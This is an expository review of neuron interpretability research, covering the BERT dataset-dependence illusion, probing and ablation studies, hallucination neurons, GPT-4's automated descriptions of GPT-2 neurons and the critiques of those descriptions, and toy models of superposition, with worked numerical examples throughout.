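The four corpora were Quora questions, a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia passages, Wikipedia itself, and a collection of novels, with 624,712 sentences in total. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the ten sentences in a corpus that activated it most. If the corpora were equally large, those ten would be about one in every 15,600 sentences in the corpus.

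They made similar lists for random directions and drew random sets of ten sentences. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each list without knowing which kind it was.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) |
| At random | 29 | 4 (14%) |

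The patterns in the neurons' lists were real, since random sentences rarely produced one. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Szegedy and colleagues had reported the same for images, although the later rotation test on AlexNet favoured single units. The patterns also changed between corpora, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that the random directions are an important control, and note that the original paper gave no confidence intervals. A rough calculation from the counts puts the uncertainty in the gap between neurons and random directions at about 20 percentage points either way, so neurons could be somewhat easier or somewhat harder to interpret than random directions. The 25 lists also came from at most 25 of the layer's 768 neurons.

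Random directions also produced clear patterns, which makes it less plausible that neuron 221 has a single, still unnamed meaning that covers both song titles and dated events. By the same reasoning, nearly every mixture of 768 neurons would have its own hidden meaning, which would be odd.

### Why the lists look meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues considered three causes. Sentences from different corpora may occupy separate regions of the 768-dimensional space. Within a region, sentences about similar things may lie close together. People may also see patterns where there are none.

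Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in only 14% of the random sets of sentences, so overeager pattern-finding explains a small part of the 80% for neurons.

For the other two, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined how BERT arranges sentences. The corpora did occupy largely separate regions, which makes sense because each is a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Almost everything in the Quora collection, for instance, is a question. Similar sentences also clustered. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from the same cluster and share a theme, which would explain why random directions did as well as neurons.

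The table uses a made-up layer with two neurons to show how these two causes combine. Each row is a tight cluster of sentences, and the last column is a mixture of the neurons, −0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2.

| Corpus | Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | 4 | 1 | −1.6 |
| Questions | Cooking | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Questions | Mathematics | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
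| Encyclopedia | Dated events | 6 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Encyclopedia | Biographies | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Encyclopedia | Plants | 2 | 7 | 4.4 |

Neuron 1 is most active for songs on the questions and for dated events on the encyclopedia. The mixture is most active for cooking and biographies, respectively. In each corpus, every direction has some cluster at its far end, so every direction gets a tidy label, but the labels for the two corpora need not match.

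Merging the corpora would hide the problem, because the top ten sentences for neuron 1 would then all be about dated events and a researcher would not learn that it also separates songs from other questions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* concludes that researchers should choose their dataset carefully or confirm an explanation on several. In this example, they would need to list the top sentences for each corpus separately to see the conflict.

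Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation, like the one that mixed the bed and lamp units, is enough to make neurons respond to several features, even without superposition.

It is also possible that neuron 221 carries signals of different strengths for songs, dates and several other things. Each corpus would then reveal the strongest signal it contained, and the label "song titles" would be incomplete rather than accidental. The random directions don't rule this out, because a random direction would also overlap with many features.

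### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept according to how widely a direction's meaning holds:

- **Global:** a higher value along the direction means more of the concept in any text.
- **Dataset-level:** this is true throughout one corpus, but not in others.
- **Local:** it is true only in a small region, such as the cluster of sentences at the far end of the direction.

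Suppose the ten Quora questions that activate a neuron most strongly are all about songs. If the concept is local, questions with middling activations may be no more likely to be about music than those with low activations. If it is dataset-level, the share of questions about music rises steadily with activation. The top-ten list looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at the whole range of activations to tell them apart. Comparing top-ten lists from several corpora can show that a concept isn't global, but not whether it is dataset-level or local.

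Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted a corpus's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Frequencies of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 would pass this test, while 3, 2, 3, 2 and 40 would fail, even though the ten sentences that activate the neuron most might all contain the token. Only two of the 120 possible orders of five different frequencies rise or fall steadily, so a token would pass by chance 1.7% of the time.

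| Where the token's frequency was monotonic | Share of neuron–token pairs |
|---|---|
| In a single corpus | 22.7% to 29.6%, depending on the corpus |
| In all four corpora | 1.9% |
| Rising in all four | 0.8% |
| Falling in all four | 0.8% |

Neurons track words within a corpus far more often than expected by chance, but only about 6% to 8% of the relationships found in any one corpus were also monotonic in the other three.

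The 1.9% is still good evidence that some meanings carry over. If a pair's results in the four corpora were independent, between 0.3% and 0.8% of pairs would be monotonic in all four, and the trends would point the same way in only one case in eight. In the real data, they pointed the same way in about five cases out of six.

The test may miss some global concepts. It requires the right order in all 20 groups, so a little noise in a rare word's frequency can break a real trend. It also counts tokens rather than ideas, so a neuron that responded to music in every dataset would fail if people wrote about "songs" on Quora and "melodies" in novels. Some of the trends that did carry over may be mundane. For example, a neuron that responded to long sentences could show a rising frequency of commas in every corpus.

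### How far the result reaches

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the final-layer vector of BERT's [CLS] token, a marker placed at the start of each input. BERT's original training did little to make this vector a good summary of a sentence, because it used the vector mainly to judge whether two passages followed each other. Engineers usually train the model further before relying on the vector for anything else, but Bolukbasi and colleagues did not. They also checked two earlier layers, 2 and 7, but only informally.

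The result is further limited because the BERT paper's neurons are residual stream coordinates, which lack the privileged basis of MLP neurons. It is therefore unsurprising that they were no easier to interpret than random directions, and this finding is little evidence about MLP neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes this difference in basis, but still describes the BERT paper as a warning that MLP neurons can seem more interpretable than they are.

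The warning about datasets applies more generally, because a neuron in any part of the network can be most active for one thing in one corpus and for something else in another.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) used no corpus in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. They studied 924 coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs, taken from all 12 layers of BERT, again without further training. For each coordinate, a program searched for the input that activated it most. The input could be any vector, not just one that stands for a word. The researchers then compared this input with the real word that activated the coordinate most.

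The artificial inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, and the best real words produced 1.3. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a word reaches only about 3% of a neuron's potential and so can't faithfully describe it. This argument is weak because BERT never receives such vectors in normal use, so the activations they produce may have nothing to do with the neuron's role.

The comparison of meanings is more informative. The artificial inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 with the closest word, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. "Sofa" and "couch" score 0.67, while "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15. For 99.7% of the neurons, the closest word wasn't the word that activated the neuron most. The program's inputs came close to the meaning of a word only when it maximized the average activation of 250 to 450 neurons at once. Because the inputs were one word long, the experiment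 can't show whether single neurons track the topic of a whole sentence.

### Information that a model holds but may not use

A coordinate could keep the same meaning in every corpus and still be unimportant to the model. Antverg and Belinkov tested this on multilingual BERT and a similar model, XLM-R. They treated each of the 768 coordinates of a word's vector as a neuron, and studied layers 2, 7 and 12. In nine languages, they looked for neurons that carry grammatical information, such as a verb's tense or a noun's gender.

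They ranked the neurons in three ways. The first uses the weights of a linear classifier, as Dalvi and colleagues did. The second adds neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a classifier that assumes activations follow a bell curve. The third, their own, uses no classifier and ranks each neuron by how much its average activation differs between, for example, masculine and feminine words.

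Researchers usually judge such a ranking by how well a classifier performs using only the top-ranked neurons. Antverg and Belinkov found that this test can reflect the quality of the classifier rather than the ranking. In about half of their 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one classifier did better with randomly ordered or lowest-ranked neurons than another did with its own top-ranked neurons. The bell-curve classifier was often more accurate, partly because it memorized which words had which label.

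They next changed neurons inside the model and checked which word it predicted. In most cases they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without changing the output. When they removed 80% to 90%, the model mostly predicted nonsensical punctuation rather than the right word with the wrong grammar.

Moving the neurons towards their values for the opposite label worked much better. For the 50 neurons in layer 2 whose averages differed most between Spanish genders, the results were:

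| What was done to the 50 neurons | Wrong word predicted | Right word, other gender |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Moved towards the other gender | 49% | 37% |

The neurons look irrelevant in the first row and important in the second. Both results are possible if the information is redundant. When 50 neurons are silenced, the other 718 can still supply the word's gender, but when those 50 signal the wrong gender, they can outweigh the rest.

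The push was also very strong. It moved the top-ranked neuron by eight times the difference between its averages for feminine and masculine words, and lower-ranked neurons by less. If the top neuron averages 0.2 for feminine words and 0.5 for masculine ones, a feminine word's 0.2 becomes 2.6, far above normal for either gender. As with the sentiment neuron held at an extreme value, this shows that the neurons can influence the output, but not that the model depends on them for ordinary text.

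Antverg and Belinkov also use the pushes as evidence for distinguishing encoded information from information the model uses. The bell-curve method chose the best small sets of neurons for predicting grammar, but the neurons it chose were usually the least effective for changing grammar. For Spanish gender in layer 2, the share of words that changed only in gender levelled off at 25% with 80 neurons chosen by the bell-curve method, 29% with 50 chosen by the linear classifier, and 37% with 50 chosen by the difference in averages.

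However, the last of these methods had an advantage. Each push was proportional to the difference between a neuron's averages, and this method picks the neurons with the largest differences, so it also moved the word's vector furthest. Comparing the other two methods avoids this problem and points to the same conclusion, though the gap is smaller.

The study also found meanings that held on new data. Of the 100 neurons whose averages differed most between singular and plural in Spanish, 70 were also in the top 100 for French, compared with 13 expected by chance. Spanish and French are closely related, though, and the bell-curve rankings rarely agreed across languages. Still, these neurons were much more consistent than neuron 221. One reason may be that an average uses every word in the dataset, while a top-ten list uses only the extremes.

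### Labels for MLP neurons

No one seems to have published a repeat of the annotation experiment on MLP neurons, but Elhage and colleagues ran a similar blind test. They showed evaluators about 20 passages that strongly activated an MLP neuron and gave them one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In ordinary transformers of five sizes, the evaluators succeeded for about 35% of neurons.

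This is well below the 80% for BERT's lists. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, since Bolukbasi and colleagues asked for any pattern in ten sentences. A narrow corpus may itself make patterns easier to find, because sentences drawn only from Quora questions, for example, already have a lot in common.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their own test, because a neuron's strong activations reveal little about what it does when it is weakly active. An informal check had already suggested this. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", mostly where the words described body parts. After a normalization step rescaled the neuron's activations, many of the weaker ones had nothing to do with either word.

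Researchers can also check an MLP neuron in a way they can't check BERT's coordinates, by examining the fixed pattern it adds to the residual stream. In a one-layer transformer, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The neuron's outgoing weights made base64 fragments more likely as the next token and English words less likely. These weights are the same for every corpus, so the evidence from them can't be an accident of the texts examined.

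*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) relies on a similar idea. It studies MLP neurons that each predict a particular next token, and argues that they may escape the illusion because they are likely to predict that token in any context. It adds that each set of top-activating texts came from at least two parts of The Pile, a large collection of text from many sources.

The mixture of sources is reassuring but not decisive, because a list could contain nine sentences from one source and one from another. A stronger test would be to make a separate list for each source and check whether the neuron predicts the same token in all of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in a specific context.

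### Hallucination neurons on new questions

Two 2026 studies test whether MLP neurons keep their meaning on new data. Both follow up a 2025 report by Gao and colleagues that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's MLP neurons can predict when it will hallucinate, that is, give a fluent but false answer. To find these "hallucination neurons", researchers train a classifier on the activity of all MLP neurons, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and select the neurons with nonzero weights.

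Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained such classifiers on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested each classifier on the other five tasks. The scores below are averages over the models. Each score is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

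| Trained on | Tested on the same task | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Law | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Moral judgement | 0.846 | 0.575 |
| Vulnerable code | 0.585 | 0.507 |

The classifiers lost most of their predictive power on new tasks, and some did worse than guessing. In one model, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, so the activity associated with wrong answers about code was associated with right answers about morality.

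Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge have different hallucination neurons. But they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including misjudging whether a financial headline is positive, which is not the same as inventing a fact. A classifier could also succeed on one task by detecting which answer the model is about to give. If a model often wrongly answers "yes" about code and often rightly answers "yes" about morality, a detector for "yes" would score below 0.5 on the second task. Task format may also matter, since the law and science classifiers transferred to each other best, at about 0.7, and both tasks are multiple-choice tests.

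Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, compared three sets of short-answer factual questions: general trivia, biomedical questions and questions from web searches. They used Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. To get clear cases, they sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions the model always got right or always got wrong.

Here the classifiers did transfer, and all six transfers were better than guessing. The classifier trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on web questions. But the cut-off between suspicious and safe often didn't transfer. The classifier trained on web questions scored 0.809 on biomedical ones, yet with its original cut-off it was right only 54% of the time, giving right and wrong answers equal weight.

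The neurons were less consistent than the classifiers. Trivia and biomedical questions shared four hallucination neurons, biomedical and web questions shared none, and no neuron was selected for all three. The selection method offers a simpler explanation for this than a change in meaning like neuron 221's. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that was not selected. The selected sets changed considerably even when Cavus and colleagues only resampled the training questions within one dataset.

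A neuron missing from the second list may therefore still have the same meaning. To test its label, researchers have to keep the neuron fixed and change the data, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. Transferring a trained classifier tests a group of neurons in the same way, and the two studies suggest that the group's meaning changes less when the topic changes than when the task does.

Neither study found that the neurons had much influence on the answers. When Vaddi and Vaddi set them to zero in three of their models, the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In Gemma, silencing nine of the neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues count this small but significant drop as support for the original causal claim, but silencing neurons that cause hallucinations should have raised accuracy. Cavus and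 colleagues did not test whether silencing the neurons also made the model worse at unrelated tasks.

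## GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons

People labeled BERT's neurons by reading ten sentences at a time, which is far too slow for a whole model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-4 write a description of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI scored each description automatically. Most scored badly, and when other researchers tested some of the best ones, the neurons often failed to respond to words that fitted the description and responded to words that didn't.

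### Explain, simulate, score

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons, or 307,200 in all. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who later tried to improve the method, describe how it works:

1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL, and find the five on which the neuron reaches its highest activation.
2. Show GPT-4 those excerpts with the neuron's activation beside each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
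3. Give GPT-4 the description and some new excerpts without activations, and have it predict the activation on each token from 0 to 10. This step is called simulation.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose the description is "days of the week" and an excerpt consists of the six tokens "see you on Tuesday at noon". GPT-4 predicts 9 for "Tuesday" and 0 for the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 1 if the neuron is active only on "Tuesday", and −0.2 if it is active only on "noon".

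The score depends heavily on the excerpts for which GPT-4 has to predict the neuron's activity. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Polysemantic neurons may have no short description that covers everything they respond to. Bills and colleagues therefore reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, usually five of each, and on random excerpts alone. Scores on random excerpts were low and fell in later layers. Scores on the mixture were more encouraging, but the mixture is an easier test because half of it consists of the extreme cases that top-activating examples already illustrate.

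Even on the mixture, the average score was only about 0.15. OpenAI's public summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, says that the "vast majority" of the descriptions scored poorly. It reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, and a later count found about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI took such a score to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, but said that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

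A low score can come from a bad description, a bad simulation or a neuron that has no simple description. Lee and colleagues tested whether the layout of the prompt caused the low scores. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, the original layout and four alternatives all scored between 0.119 and 0.124 on randomly chosen neurons, so layout made little difference.

Another experiment suggests that the neurons were part of the problem. Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that GPT-4 could describe well. They repeatedly had GPT-4 describe a direction, then adjusted the direction to match the activations that the description implied. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The result shows that the layer contains directions with simple descriptions, but it doesn't show that the model uses them, because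 the search adjusted each direction to raise its score.

### Replacing a neuron with its description

Bills and colleagues also had a way to test a description inside the model. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the ones GPT-4 had predicted, and measured how much GPT-2 XL's predictions of the next token changed. They compared this with the change from fixing the neuron at its average:

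ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

If replacing a neuron's activations with their average changes the model's predictions by 0.010, and replacing them with GPT-4's predicted activations changes the predictions by 0.004, the ablation score is 0.6. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation score, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

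The ablation score measures how well a description can stand in for a neuron, but not how much the neuron matters. If both changes in the model's output were a hundred times smaller, the score would still be 0.6, even though removing the neuron would barely affect the output.

### A description that fits the top twenty

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of 100,000 passages. The 20 passages that activate it most are all about the weather, so GPT-4 describes it as responding to weather. Over the whole collection, the counts are:

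| | Neuron active | Neuron silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the weather | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| About something else | 880 | 98,920 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of passages fitting the description on which the neuron is active, here 120 / 200 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the neuron's activity that the description covers, here 120 / 1,000 = 0.12. (Zhou and colleagues used "precision" differently, for the share of a unit's strongest image segments that fitted its label.) The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are:

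F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.20

Recall is 100% on the top 20 passages alone. The description is wrong about 960 of the 100,000 passages, so adding five random ones would have a 95% chance of revealing no mistakes.

### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured the precision and recall of GPT-4's descriptions of 300 neurons, chosen at random from those with a score of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the description.

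The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, with an F1 of 0.56. The neurons didn't activate on about a third of the words that their descriptions covered, and about half of their activity was on text that the descriptions didn't cover. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, described as responding to colours, didn't activate on "magenta".

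The descriptions did clearly better than chance, since randomly pairing descriptions with neurons gave an F1 of zero. But among these top-scoring neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't mean a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

The recall figure of 0.50 is harder to interpret partly because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that a high-scoring description captures a neuron's strongest responses. Recall also depends on how many sentences of each kind the researchers included, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary text. The precision figure is more damaging, because a neuron that responds to days of the week should respond to "Thursday" wherever it appears.

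Some errors may come from ambiguous wording. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Huang and colleagues left out ambiguous sentences, but suggest that a formal language might suit descriptions better than English. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) develops a structured language for this purpose.

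Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons with similar descriptions. They trained a classifier to predict from the neurons' activations whether a text fitted the description. With 16 such neurons the F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons from a single layer reached 0.69. As with sentiment in the Amazon review model, many neurons carried information about a concept, so a good result from a group is weak evidence that its labels are right.

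### Swapping activations between sentences

The second test checked whether neurons with a given description affect the model's behaviour. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, then copying its activation from the first sentence into the second should make the model answer 2001.

Huang and colleagues ran swaps like this for numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time, which together cover 27% of GPT-4's descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they swapped increasing shares of a layer's neurons, or of several layers' neurons, and chose them in three ways:

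| How they chose the neurons | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring descriptions of the concept | About the same as random on most tasks |
| Activity that tracked words for the concept | Much larger than random |
| At random | Baseline |

Number neurons were the exception. Choosing them by description worked better than choosing at random, but much worse than choosing them by activity.

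The layers did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the descriptions mostly failed to identify them. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept had 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Huang and colleagues chose those neurons using the test sentences themselves, which gives them some advantage in the comparison but can't explain why the neurons chosen by their descriptions did no better than random ones.

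Swapping a single neuron didn't change the answer on any task tested, though redundancy could explain this, as in the earlier ablations. OpenAI had also said that its method describes only what activates a neuron, not its effects on later layers. A neuron that responds to full stops might help capitalize the next word or might count sentences, and "full stops" would describe both. The swaps don't refute OpenAI's claims, but they show that someone who wants to change how a model handles verbs can't rely on the descriptions to find the right neurons.

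### Why high scores can mislead

A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Huang and colleagues point out that this description could easily get a perfect score, because five random excerpts will rarely contain "2001". The description's precision would be only 0.5 if the two years were tested equally often.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* turns this kind of error into a general test of scoring methods. The researchers started with neurons for which they had a well-matching concept, and made the concept too broad by marking random extra inputs as examples of it until the number of examples had doubled. A reliable score should then fall. They also made the concept too narrow by unmarking half of its examples. The table gives the share of neurons whose score fell by a noticeable amount:

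| Scoring method | Concept too broad | Concept too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 60.3% | 87.8% |
| F1 | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| Recall only | 0% | 98.7% |

Correlation itself works well, but it is poor at detecting descriptions that are too broad when half of the inputs are sampled from a neuron's highest activations. The paper gives this as the reason Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for descriptions that OpenAI had scored highly.

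It explains the low precision better than the low recall. The test for narrow concepts removes labels at random, so many of the top-activating inputs lose theirs and the score drops. But a description written from the top-activating inputs will fit those inputs and miss others, as the weather description above does. Sampling top and random inputs is much less likely to catch those misses. Human judges don't necessarily help, because studies that use paid raters also typically show them only the highest-activating inputs, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues report in *Beyond Top Activations*.

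The mixture of excerpts also lets a rule get a fair score without any description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) re-examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every other token averaged 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions, averaged 0.160. The rule scored higher on 287 of the 400 neurons.

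If a neuron is equally active on 4 of the 64 tokens in each top excerpt and inactive everywhere else, the rule scores 0.18 without identifying any of those tokens. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it didn't use this rule. But a description could score 0.2 just by helping GPT-4 tell which excerpts are the top ones.

Chen also found that the descriptions contain information about the neurons. Another simulator, a commercial model called Jev, scored 0.197 with GPT-4's descriptions and 0.017 when Chen shuffled them among the neurons.

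### Better describers

By 2024, automatic descriptions had caught up with human ones on this kind of test. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the research group Transluce, for about five cents each. Each neuron got separate descriptions for its strongly positive and strongly negative activations, because these neurons can have both.

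The main improvement was to write many descriptions of each neuron and keep the best. For one neuron, the candidates ranged from a vague phrase about technical information, which scored 0.01, to a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which had written the candidates, on the winning descriptions and had it write 25 new candidates for each neuron. On 100 neurons, the best automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, even though the expert could revise each description after seeing its score. OpenAI had found in 2023 that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's.

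The improvement is much smaller than the rise from 0.15 to 0.61 suggests, because Choi and colleagues studied a different model, tested each description on 20 top-activating excerpts and only 5 random ones, and used a simulator trained for the task. With a general-purpose simulator, the same automatic descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's scored 0.34.

The descriptions still mainly cover a neuron's strongest responses. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and report that some neurons labeled "bible" were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tested how much this matters by comparing Transluce's descriptions with their own, which are based on a neuron's weights instead of its top-activating text. They split the weights into components that each favour a small set of words, have a language model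 describe each component, and merge the descriptions.

An AI judge then read passages that activated a neuron and picked the description that better explained each one. On passages ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, the new descriptions won 63% to 69% of the comparisons, their largest margins over Transluce's. This supports the idea that Transluce's descriptions miss much of what neurons do at moderate activations. However, the judge saw only passages that activated the neuron, so a description could win by covering more of them without being penalized for also fitting passages that don't activate it.

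Avrahamy and colleagues also tested their descriptions of single components on new text. For each description, a language model wrote 40 examples that fitted it and 40 that didn't. The description passed if the neuron's average activation was reliably higher on the examples that fitted. Depending on the model and layer, between 46% and 71% of descriptions passed, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Many descriptions therefore failed to predict activations on new text, even by this weak standard.

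Neurons that respond to several unrelated things remain hard to describe, and a single description of one can still score highly. *DUNE* (2026) examines a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its single description scored 0.93 on an automated test. *DUNE* splits such neurons into more specific subunits, while *NeuronScope* (2026) splits the description into separate conditions for activation. Descriptions of features learned by a sparse autoencoder can also be too broad. In an informal check, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about half were near-perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

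Better descriptions have revealed less about what neurons contribute to a model's behaviour. Avrahamy and colleagues removed single components from neurons' outgoing weights and had the model list words associated with the altered weights. Words associated with the removed component became 87% to 90% less common, while words associated with the neuron's other components did not. This is good evidence that the components describe what a neuron can add to the residual stream. But the experiment fed the neuron's weights directly into the model, so it doesn't show whether removing a component would change the model's answer to an ordinary question.

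## Replacing neurons with learned features

Splitting a neuron's description into parts still treats the neuron as the thing to explain. Many researchers now look instead for features, which are directions learned from a network's activity. They switched mainly because so many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Features are usually easier to label than neurons, but the labels can fail in some of the same ways.

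### Neurons with several meanings

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron (here, a whole feature map) in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When they generated images to excite it, the images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not some subtle property that cats and cars share. They call such neurons polysemantic.

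Polysemantic neurons make a network's connections hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

The same network suggests how these neurons may arise. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

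Superposition would also explain why a neuron's label can hold on one dataset and fail on another. A neuron that responds to both dogs and cars would look like a dog detector in photographs without cars.

The ablation studies seem to have contributed little to the move away from neurons. *Zoom In* cites Morcos and colleagues and Donnelly and Roegiest, but Olah and colleagues disagree with the views that meaningful features matter less than uninterpretable ones and that people have misunderstood seemingly interpretable neurons. After studying neurons for thousands of hours, they believe that most neurons, or in some cases other directions, are understandable.

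The best example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is a family of neurons that detect curves. The paper examines moderate activations as well as strong ones, tests the neurons on artificial curves and rotated images, and traces which later neurons use the signal. It also reports that setting the weights by hand produced neurons that behaved much like the originals. These tests cover far more than top-activating examples do, although the paper acknowledges that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else.

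The BERT experiment had more influence on how researchers test labels. *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), one of the first attempts to deal with polysemantic neurons in language models, cites it as a warning. An early version of the main paper on superposition cites the ablation and sentiment neuron studies but not the BERT paper.

### Three features in two neurons

That paper is by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks on artificial data so that they would know exactly which features the networks had to represent. The simplest network squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list of activations h and then tries to recover the original:

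h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative totals into zero. Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. A neuron here is one entry of h.

With three equally important and equally rare features and only two neurons, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The directions could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). With b at zero, the network then behaves as follows:

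| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Totals before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 only | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 only | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers any feature that appears alone, because ReLU sets the unwanted −0.5s to zero. Two features that appear together interfere, so each comes out at half strength, and three cancel out completely.

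Neuron 1's activation changes with all three features, and neuron 2's changes with two of them. Each neuron would still respond to at least two features if the triangle were rotated. A feature has no effect on a neuron only when the feature's direction is perpendicular to the neuron's axis, and at most one of the three directions can be.

Whether this is worth the interference depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is independently either absent or present at strength 1. The network could instead give two features a neuron each and always guess the average for the third. The expected squared errors are:

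| How often each feature is present | Two features with a neuron each | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

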